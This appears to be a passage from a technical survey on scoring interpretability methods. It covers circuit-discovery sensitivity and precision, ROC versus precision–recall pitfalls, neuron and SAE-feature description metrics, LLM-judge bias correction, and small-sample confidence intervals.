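According to an appendix, the manual circuit has 262 edges. ACDC found 68 of them, an apparent edge sensitivity of 26%, and missed the other 194. This result and the count of component types are both correct, but the count doesn't show how many members or connections of each type ACDC found. The number of types also depends on who groups the components. For example, Haklay and colleagues sort the same circuit into two functional groups.

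The 26% is also an imprecise measure of failure. Some of the 194 missed edges may be in the reference only because a rule joins every member of one group to every member of another. But including all the query connections from the manual analysis would have made the reference larger and the sensitivity lower.

This run used the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years as its measure, for which ACDC's AUC was 0.461. The run can have perfect precision despite the poor AUC because it is only one point on the curve, with a false-positive rate of zero and a sensitivity of 26%. If sensitivity stayed at 26% at every other threshold, the AUC would be 0.26. The low AUC means that more lenient thresholds add many unlisted edges before they recover the missing ones.

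IOI shows the same trade-off. In one run, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues listed, for a precision of 100% and a head sensitivity of 35%. With a much lower threshold, it selected 443 edges and recovered the negative name movers, but it also included unlisted heads such as 9.2 and 11.11. Even if all 443 edges had been correct, the edge sensitivity would have been only 43%.

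### Why ROC curves flatter when mechanisms are rare

Suppose a method finds 80% of the edges in the IOI circuit with a false-positive rate of 2%. On a ROC curve, this point is close to the top left corner, where a perfect method would be. In a graph of 32,000 edges, 1,041 of which are in the circuit, the method finds 833 true edges and wrongly reports 619 of the other 30,959. Its precision is 833/1,452, or about 57%, so more than four in ten of the edges it reports are not in the circuit.

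The same two rates give a much lower precision for smaller circuits:

| True edges out of 32,000 | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,041 (IOI) | 833 | 619 | 57% |
| 262 (Greater-Than) | 210 | 635 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 638 | 11% |

All three rows correspond to the same point on a ROC curve, because neither axis depends on how common the true edges are.

The AUC makes this worse by giving equal weight to every part of the horizontal axis. Once the false-positive rate on IOI exceeds 1,041/30,959, or 3.4%, false positives outnumber all the true edges, so most claims must be false even if the method finds every true edge. The other 96.6% of the axis therefore covers thresholds that nobody would want to use. In an extreme case, a method could find no true edges until the false-positive rate reached 3.4%, then find all of them. Its AUC would be 0.966, but at most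 half of its claims would be true at any threshold.

### Precision–recall curves, Jaccard overlap and structural Hamming distance

A precision–recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against sensitivity, so many false claims result in low precision. However, the precision expected from guessing depends on the circuit. Random claims have a precision of about 3.3% on IOI and 0.8% on Greater-Than, while their AUC is about 0.5 on both. A precision of 20% would be about 6 times the precision of guessing on IOI and about 24 times on Greater-Than. Precision–recall curves are good for comparing methods on one circuit, but the areas under them shouldn't be averaged over circuits that contain very different fractions of the candidate parts.

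Two other measures summarise a single set of claims. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges in both the claimed and the reference circuit, divided by the number in either:

Jaccard overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is FP + FN, the number of edges one would have to add or delete to turn the claimed circuit into the reference. It can also count reversed edges, but these can't occur in a transformer because edges only run from earlier components to later ones.

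The table compares ACDC's Greater-Than result with that of an imaginary method that finds all 262 listed edges and adds 194 unlisted ones.

| | ACDC | Imaginary method |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 68 | 262 |
| False positives | 0 | 194 |
| False negatives | 194 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0.6% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.26 | 0.57 |
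| SHD | 194 | 194 |

ACDC and the imaginary method have the same SHD, although ACDC makes only omissions and the imaginary method makes only false claims. Jaccard overlap is higher for the imaginary method because it shares more edges with the reference, and the measure doesn't depend on how the errors divide between the two types. Someone looking for a few reliable edges to study would prefer ACDC's result, but an auditor who must not overlook any part of a mechanism would prefer the imaginary method's. Sensitivity and precision together distinguish the two methods, and readers can calculate any of these measures if an evaluator reports the three raw counts.

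SHD also depends heavily on the size of the circuit. A method that claims nothing has an SHD equal to the number of listed edges, which is 262 for Greater-Than. The method above with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate would have an SHD of 687 on that circuit, so by this measure it would be worse than claiming nothing.

Jaccard overlap also needs a baseline, because even the same method rarely finds the same circuit twice. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times in each condition, with freshly sampled prompts. Two runs on words of similar frequency overlapped by 0.795 on average in Pythia-70M, the smallest model they studied, but by only 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B, the largest. If two circuits are the same size, a Jaccard overlap of J means that each contains a share 2J/(1 + J) of the other. An evaluator who used one Pythia-1.4B run as the reference for another would therefore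 measure ACDC's sensitivity as only about 56%. Some of the drop between the models comes from sparsity, since ACDC kept 30.9% of the edges in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01.

### Faster methods on InterpBench

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge, which makes it slow on large graphs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from a single forward and backward pass. As Seth and colleagues set it out, the score for an edge from component u to component v is

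s(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ,

where xᵤ and x′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the score for the behaviour, and the gradient measures how sensitive L is to v's input. If the outputs differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the edge's score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Patching that edge should lower L by about 0.8.

The estimate can be poor because it uses the gradient at only one point, and a model's response isn't linear. A variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. Both methods then keep the highest-scoring edges.

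CircuitLasso, introduced by Yin and colleagues, infers a circuit from activations recorded on many prompts, without intervening on the model. It predicts each component's activations as a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and each remaining weight becomes a claimed edge. Such an edge means that one component's activity helps predict another's, which is weaker evidence than a patching experiment provides.

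Yin and colleagues compared the three methods on 17 InterpBench models, the 16 main ones and the simplified IOI model. They report the average SHD for all 17 and divide the errors on the 16 main models into spurious and missed edges. Those 16 models have 53 true edges, an average of 3.3 each, so the reported averages are enough to calculate approximate pooled sensitivities and precisions.

| Method | Mean SHD, 17 models | Spurious edges per model | Missed edges per model | Edge sensitivity | Precision | Seconds per model |
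|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso (linear) | 3.16 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 43% | 76% | 16.3 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 50% | 75% | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 0.85 | about 2.2 | about 33% | about 56% | 33.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times faster. The figures support this, and the two had identical SHDs on 11 of the 16 main models. But an SHD of about three is large for a circuit with about three edges. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the true edges and EAP-IG missed half. Reporting no edges would have given an average SHD of 3.3 on the 16 main models, compared with 2.4 for CircuitLasso, 2.2 for EAP-IG and 3.1 for EAP. On the model with the worst results, which has eight true edges, all three methods made at least 11 errors, while reporting no edges would have produced eight.

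Omissions made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. These are shares of each method's errors, so the first figure doesn't mean that CircuitLasso missed 81% of the true edges. Yin and colleagues also call 0.44 and 1.90 false-positive and false-negative rates, but these are average numbers of edges per model, not fractions of the actual negatives and positives.

The overall averages depend heavily on one model. Subtracting the 16 main models from the totals leaves an SHD of about 16 on the IOI model for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, and about 12 for EAP. EAP, the worst method overall, was therefore the best on IOI. The IOI model accounts for roughly 30% of the other two methods' errors because SHD gives the most weight to the largest circuits. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had the lowest average SHD, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

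### Overlap with the canonical IOI heads

Seth and colleagues tested six methods on the original IOI task in GPT-2 small, using CircuitKIT, their software library for finding and testing circuits. They compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components with a list of 15 canonical IOI heads. Removing the backup and "fuzzy" heads from Wang and colleagues' list of 26 also leaves 15. Because the two sets are the same size, sensitivity and precision are equal.

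They also measured faithfulness in two ways. The patching test replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, and the ablation test sets them to zero. In both, a score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's performance.

| Method | Canonical heads in the top 15 | Jaccard overlap | Patching | Ablation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 (60%) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 |
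| EAP-IG | 9 (60%) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 |
| EAP-GP, which adapts the path along which it averages gradients | 10 (67%) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 |
| IBCircuit, which learns which components to keep | 5 (33%) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 (13%) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 |
| CD-T, which traces the relevant part of each activation | 0 (0%) | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 |

CD-T is the most surprising case, because its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 for faithfulness even though its top 15 included none of the canonical heads. Every claim was false when judged by overlap, but the faithfulness scores suggest that CD-T found a circuit that can do the task.

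Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLPs, which can't be scored against a list of heads. The other three were heads that aren't on the list, and three claims are too few to estimate CD-T's precision well. The overlap and faithfulness scores also seem to be for different sets of components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs in total, and Seth and colleagues chose the circuits for the faithfulness tests with a sparsity setting of 0.3, which can't correspond to just 15 components. Some canonical heads could therefore be in CD-T's full circuit but rank below fifteenth. CD-T's result is good evidence that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee agreement with the reference, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has a second IOI mechanism without the canonical heads.

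ACDC's poor result also needs careful interpretation. Choosing 15 of the 144 heads at random would include 1.6 canonical heads on average, so the two that ACDC found are hardly better than chance. ACDC did much better in Conmy and colleagues' tests, where it selected edges and the number of edges wasn't fixed. Seth and colleagues attribute the difference to converting its edges into a fixed number of components, not to the search itself. ACDC's top 15 included every head in layer 10, which contains one name mover and one negative name mover. These may be the two canonical heads it found.

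### Scoring by source instead of edge

Evaluators sometimes credit a method for finding the component an edge starts from, even if the method got the edge's destination wrong. Suppose a reference lists 40 edges, four from each of 10 source components. One method finds one correct edge from each source. Another also reports one edge from each source, but gets every destination wrong.

| | Edge sensitivity | Edge precision | Source sensitivity | Source precision |
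|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct edge per source | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One wrong edge per source | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods score perfectly at the source level. Source-level scoring is a fair test of claims about which components take part, but it can't support claims about how they connect.

The same problem affects faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits in two ways. In the edge-level test, the selected edges carried activations from the clean prompt and all other edges carried activations from the corrupted prompt. In the source-level test, if a component had at least one selected edge, all its outgoing edges carried clean activations. The source-level test therefore included clean activations from edges that the method had not selected, which raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit that appeared to do the task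 in the source-level test could thus have an edge-level accuracy of 15% or less.

The 85 points measure accuracy on the copying task, not overlap with a reference, so they can't be used to correct a sensitivity or precision, but they show how much a circuit can depend on connections that nobody claimed were part of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that, in models larger than Pythia-160M, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a working path. By contrast, in CircuitKIT, which kept or removed whole components, EAP-IG's patching score was 1.00 and ACDC's was 0.21. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their tasks, models and circuit sizes differed, but a ranking of methods based on components can't be assumed to hold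 for edges.

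## Scoring claims about what a part or feature does

An evaluator can check whether head 9.9 belongs to the IOI circuit by looking for it in a list. The claim that head 9.9 copies the remaining name is harder to score, because the evaluator first has to decide what would make it right or wrong. The evaluator can turn the description into a prediction, such as which inputs will activate a neuron, and count how often the prediction holds. This method doesn't require a known correct description. If there is one, the evaluator can instead compare the two descriptions, but a person or a model has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

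### Turning a description into a classifier

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description of a neuron as a claim that the neuron activates on every input that fits the description and on no others. The description then works as a classifier that predicts which inputs activate the neuron.

One neuron they tested in GPT-2 XL (a larger version of GPT-2 small) was described as "years, specifically four-digit years". It activated on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on "2003" in another sentence. It also activated in a sentence about revamping a website, which contained no year.

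The evaluator needs two sets of inputs to count both kinds of error. Suppose one set has 20 sentences that each contain a year, and the neuron activates on the year in 13 of them. The description's precision is 13/20, or 65%. The other set has 20 passages that activate the neuron, and in 10 of them the activating word is a year. The description's recall is 10/20, or 50%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

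F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57.

These definitions treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction. Someone using the neuron to detect years would reverse these roles and report 50% precision and 65% recall for the same results. Published studies use both conventions (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*), so an evaluator should always say which one applies.

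Precision also depends on how the evaluator chooses inputs that fit the description. *SAGE* (2025), which introduced an automatic method for describing SAE features, gives the example of a feature whose published description was English contractions ending in "n't". The feature activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". If an evaluator tests ten contractions equally often and only "can't" activates the feature, the precision is 10%. If the evaluator draws contractions from ordinary text and 30% of them are "can't", the precision is 30%.

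A description's wording can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues cite the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If a neuron activates on all ten full stops in a test set and on none of the ten question marks, the description has a precision of 100% when read as covering only full stops and 50% when read as covering both. More than 30% of the descriptions in the collection they studied contained the phrase "related to", which has no clear limits.

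### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

That collection came from Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they gave GPT-4 the description, asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of test passages, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The descriptions of about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

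Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these top-scoring neurons, chosen at random. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 produced 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating words fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

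On average, these highly rated descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so they were wrong about more than a third of the inputs they covered and missed half of the inputs that activated the neuron. Their mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions, so they did contain real information. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, partly because every neuron in the sample had a score between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range.

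The way Bills and colleagues chose passages explains how a poor description could get a high score. They used ten passages per neuron, five of which activated it most strongly and five of which were random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake is

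1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%.

The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, although its precision is 50% on a test with equal numbers of both years.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For example, they patched the chosen neurons in "The year after 2023 is" with their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. On most tasks, patching neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as patching randomly chosen ones. Patching neurons whose activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect, so the test could detect a difference. A description can therefore be fairly accurate about when a neuron activates, which is all that precision and recall over inputs measure, without identifying what the model uses to do the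 task.

These results are for GPT-4 in 2023. Today's models may write better descriptions, but overly broad ones still occur. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. The feature's description was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature, which actually responded to the Dart programming language. This example and the one from *SAGE* showcase new methods that did better, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are.

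### Testing the scores themselves

A score for descriptions is useful only if it gets worse when the description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores from the literature and from standard statistics by putting them in the same form. Each score is a function of two lists, one of how strongly the neuron activates on each input and one of whether the described concept is present in it. Methods also differ in who or what fills in the second list, whether they score whole inputs or single tokens, and which inputs they use. The inputs should differ from those used to write the description, because otherwise the description can fit accidental patterns.

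Their introductory example is a neuron that activates on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct description, "pet", ties with the broader "animal" on recall and with the narrower "dog" and "cat" on precision. Only Jaccard overlap scores it above all three.

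Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They start with a concept that describes the neuron correctly and alter the list of inputs that contain it:

- **Missing labels:** remove the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** add the concept to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

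A score passes if both changes lower it by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The checks were run on real neurons in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
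| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation, inputs chosen at random | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
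| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Jaccard overlap | 94% | 100% | Passes |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare, which is also why ROC curves are misleading for small circuits. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 100,000 inputs, exactly those that contain the concept. Doubling the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept adds 10 wrong labels. Jaccard overlap then falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only to 0.9999 and the area under the ROC curve only to 0.99995. The problem is especially serious for SAE features because they are meant to activate rarely.

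The two versions of correlation differ only in how they choose inputs, and the one that fails is close to the method of Bills and colleagues. When half of the inputs strongly activate the neuron, too few of the rest contain the concept without activating it. This explains why the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested could have high correlation scores but mediocre F1 scores.

Missing labels lower recall and extra labels lower precision, so an evaluator needs both measures to detect both changes. With generated texts, the evaluator can usually estimate only precision, by checking whether inputs that fit a description activate the neuron. Finding what the description misses requires other inputs with reliable labels.

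Passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a score works well. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, while recall got 0.67 and correlation with specially chosen inputs got 0.66. F1 and Jaccard overlap pass the checks but got 0.81, barely better than precision (0.80), which fails one. F1 and Jaccard overlap require a cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, which discards information about how strongly the neuron activates.

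### Matching autoencoder columns to true features

In an ordinary model, researchers can test a column of a sparse autoencoder only against a written description of it. SynthSAEBench generates its data from known features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can test each column against the features themselves. They match each column to the feature whose direction has the highest absolute cosine similarity with it, and treat the column as a detector of that feature. The column's precision is the share of its activations on which the feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the column activates. They average each measure over all the columns.

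The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations several times, using only the first 128 columns, then the first 512, and so on. Its mean F1 peaked at about 0.88. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the average number of active columns per sample from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell. At the peak F1, precision and recall must each have averaged at least 0.88/(2 − 0.88), or about 0.79, because that is the average one would need if the other were perfect.

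For comparison, logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct answers provided, had a mean precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the features. However, the probes had two advantages besides being trained on the correct answers. They were tested on the 4,096 most common features, and each had its own activation threshold chosen to maximise F1, whereas a column counted as active whenever its coefficient was above zero.

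The rule for matching columns to features can greatly change the score. Suppose an autoencoder has four columns and the data contain four features. Three columns each detect "dog" with an F1 of 0.9, and the fourth detects "cat" with an F1 of 0.8.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score each column against its nearest feature | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/4 | 0.875 |
| Use each feature only once, so that two columns score zero | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 | 0.425 |
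| Count the features that have a column | 2/4 | 50% |

The nearest-feature rule gives credit for the duplicates and does not penalize the two missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this rule for F1, but they also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features matched divided by the number of columns. In the example, uniqueness is 50%, which would reveal the duplicates.

A separate measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), uses one-to-one matching. An algorithm pairs columns with features to maximize total similarity, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. This prevents duplicates from getting full credit, but it ignores unmatched features, so an autoencoder with 4,096 columns could have a perfect MCC while missing three quarters of the features. Both F1 and MCC therefore measure how good the columns are more than how many features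 the autoencoder found.

Both rules match every column to a feature. Even a column that points in a random direction has a nearest feature among the 16,384, with an expected similarity of about 0.15, so that value is a more sensible baseline than zero. The evaluator could set a minimum similarity or F1 and count any column below it as a false claim. Another rule is to match each column to the feature that gives it the highest F1. This can only raise the score, since the evaluator picks the best of 16,384 results, and some of those will be good by luck if the sample is small. An evaluator who uses this rule should choose the matches on one sample and calculate F1 on another.

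### Labelling the roles of circuit components

Evaluators can test claims about whole components on the semi-synthetic models in InterpBench, because the program behind each model specifies what each component should do. Khan and colleagues added role labels to 84 of their circuits, forming a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. Each of its 163 components has a short written description and one of five tags.

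| Tag | Type | Role | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of a token and gives a yes-or-no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

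They tested an agent called HyVE, a language model that can write and run code. HyVE is told which components form the circuit and sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it does the following:

1. Record the component's activations or attention patterns.
2. Propose a hypothesis about its role.
3. Test the hypothesis with an intervention such as patching.
4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, propose another, up to a limit of three.

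HYVE's language model receives the five tags only after it has examined every component. It then assigns one tag to each component and writes the descriptions. It also describes the task the whole circuit performs.

A tag is correct only if it exactly matches the reference. Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each component's description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and each task description as wrong or correct. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two judges' scores, because they consider it worse to credit a false explanation than to reject an incomplete one.

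| Model running HyVE | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests according to human raters, but nearly half of its code failed, so it often had no usable result.

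Tag accuracy looks better than it is because each tag applies to only one type of component (MLP or attention head), and HyVE has access to the type. Calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 72 + 32 = 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely higher. Claude's 79% closes about 42% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

A description can also be wrong when the tag is correct. In the model that computes the fraction of x's, HyVE correctly tagged the attention head as an aggregator, but wrote that it attends mostly to positions containing an x. The head actually attends equally to all positions up to the current one, so the description was only partly correct. On the input x, a, c, x, equal attention at the last position averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 to give the right answer of 1/2, while attending only to the x's would give 1.

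One column can't be subtracted from the other, because description quality gives half marks to partly correct descriptions. Claude's 0.58 could mean that 58% of the descriptions were correct and the rest wrong, or that 16% were correct and the rest partly correct. A report should therefore give the number of descriptions that were correct, partly correct and wrong.

Task accuracy is a weaker test of whether an agent understands the mechanism, because the agent may be able to guess the task from the example inputs and outputs alone. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same Claude model as HyVE but without its fixed procedure. Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy, but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded it in four.

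The ranking of models also changed on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for the ten components of its addition circuit and had three people rate HyVE's descriptions of them. With Claude, eight descriptions were right and two were partly right. With GPT-5.4, six were right and three were partly right. With Gemini, which had the highest description quality on the built circuits, one was right and two were partly right. Gemini often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. Ten components from one circuit are too few to establish a ranking, but the change is another sign that results on built circuits may not carry over to ordinary models.

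### How a judge's mistakes change the estimate

Description quality and task accuracy depend on both the judges and the descriptions. Khan and colleagues checked the judges against two people who rated the same outputs without knowing which model had produced them. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 68 component descriptions, κ was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the lower human score and the lower judge score. On 40 task descriptions, the figures were 0.96 and 0.80.

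This is good agreement, but κ doesn't show whether the judges are too generous or too strict. To correct an estimate, the evaluator needs the judge's own sensitivity q₁, the share of correct descriptions it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect ones it rejects. If a share θ of the descriptions is really correct, the judge will on average accept a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

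Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If half of the descriptions are correct, this judge accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of them. The correction recovers the true value, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The judge can overestimate or underestimate the share of correct descriptions, depending on the method being judged.

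| Truly correct | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge makes poor methods look better and very good methods look worse, which shrinks the measured differences between them. When q₁ and q₀ are unknown, the evaluator can estimate them by having people label a sample of the judge's cases. The formula works for right-or-wrong judgments such as task accuracy. For a three-level scale, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge mistakes each true score for each of the others.

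Taking the lower of two scores doesn't remove the bias. Suppose both judges have the error rates above and half of the descriptions are correct. If the judges make mistakes independently, both accept a correct description 81% of the time and an incorrect one 9% of the time, so the estimate is 45%, which is too low. If they always make the same mistakes, the estimate is still 60%. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. On AgenticInterpBench, Claude's component descriptions averaged 0.59 with the GPT-5.4 judge, 0.68 with the Gemini judge, and 0.58 under the lower-score rule.

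Comparisons between methods can also be biased, because a judge may be more easily convinced by one model's writing than by another's. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct descriptions from both. If it accepts 30% of the first model's incorrect descriptions and 40% of the second's, the first will appear to be right 60% of the time and the second 65%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same error rates for every model without a justification, and warns that a small remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

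Claude and Gemini scored 0.58 and 0.59 on description quality, a difference too small to show which model writes better descriptions. The GPT-5.4 judge scored Gemini higher, 0.60 to 0.59, and the Gemini judge scored Claude higher, 0.68 to 0.67. Neither judge favoured its own model on description quality, although each gave its own model a higher task accuracy score than the other judge did. Qwen's score of 0.25 is far enough below both that judge bias is unlikely to explain the gap.

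## How uncertain an estimate from a few known mechanisms is

A method that recovers all five mechanisms in a reference set has a sensitivity of 100% on those five, but its sensitivity on other mechanisms could be much lower. Five successes are little evidence, even if every item in the reference set is correct and the evaluator scores every claim without error. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

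An interval only makes sense if the sample represents a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes that the questions in a language-model test are random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions, and an evaluator of interpretability methods has to assume the same about mechanisms. If the evaluator only wants to know how much of the IOI list one run recovered, 20 of 26 heads is an exact count and needs no interval. An interval is needed when the evaluator uses that count to predict how the method will do on other mechanisms. Known circuits aren't really random draws, because they are the ones researchers were able to work out, and an interval doesn't account for the resulting bias.

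### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for a proportion p̂ observed in n trials relies on the normal approximation:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This interval works for large samples, where p̂ follows a bell curve and p̂(1 − p̂) is a good estimate of the variance. With 5 successes out of 5, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width and implies certainty. With 3 false alarms in 90 negatives, the interval's lower end is below zero.

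The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which a result at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For 5 of 5, the lower limit solves p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 48%.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates its width from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed proportion. With z = 1.96, the limits are

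[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 5 of 5, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²) = 5/8.84 = 57%.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 mechanisms found | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 20 of 26 heads found | 61% to 93% | 58% to 89% | 56% to 91% |
| 0 of 30 negatives flagged | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
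| 3 of 90 negatives flagged | −0.4% to 7.0% | 1.1% to 9.3% | 0.7% to 9.4% |

ACDC's recovery of 5 of 5 component types would therefore be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 48%, even if the five types were independent.

The choice of interval matters most when the true rate is high and the set is small. Suppose a method's true rate is 90% and an evaluator tests it on five known mechanisms. The normal interval contains the true rate only if the method finds three or four of the five, which happens 40% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval 99%.

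Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in simulated language-model tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the score, also gave intervals that missed too often. For 5 of 5, its interval has zero width, since every resample of five successes has five successes. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at all sample sizes. For 5 of 5, the Bayesian lower limit is 54%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to Clopper–Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary, though an evaluator who wants a guaranteed minimum coverage may accept the extra width.

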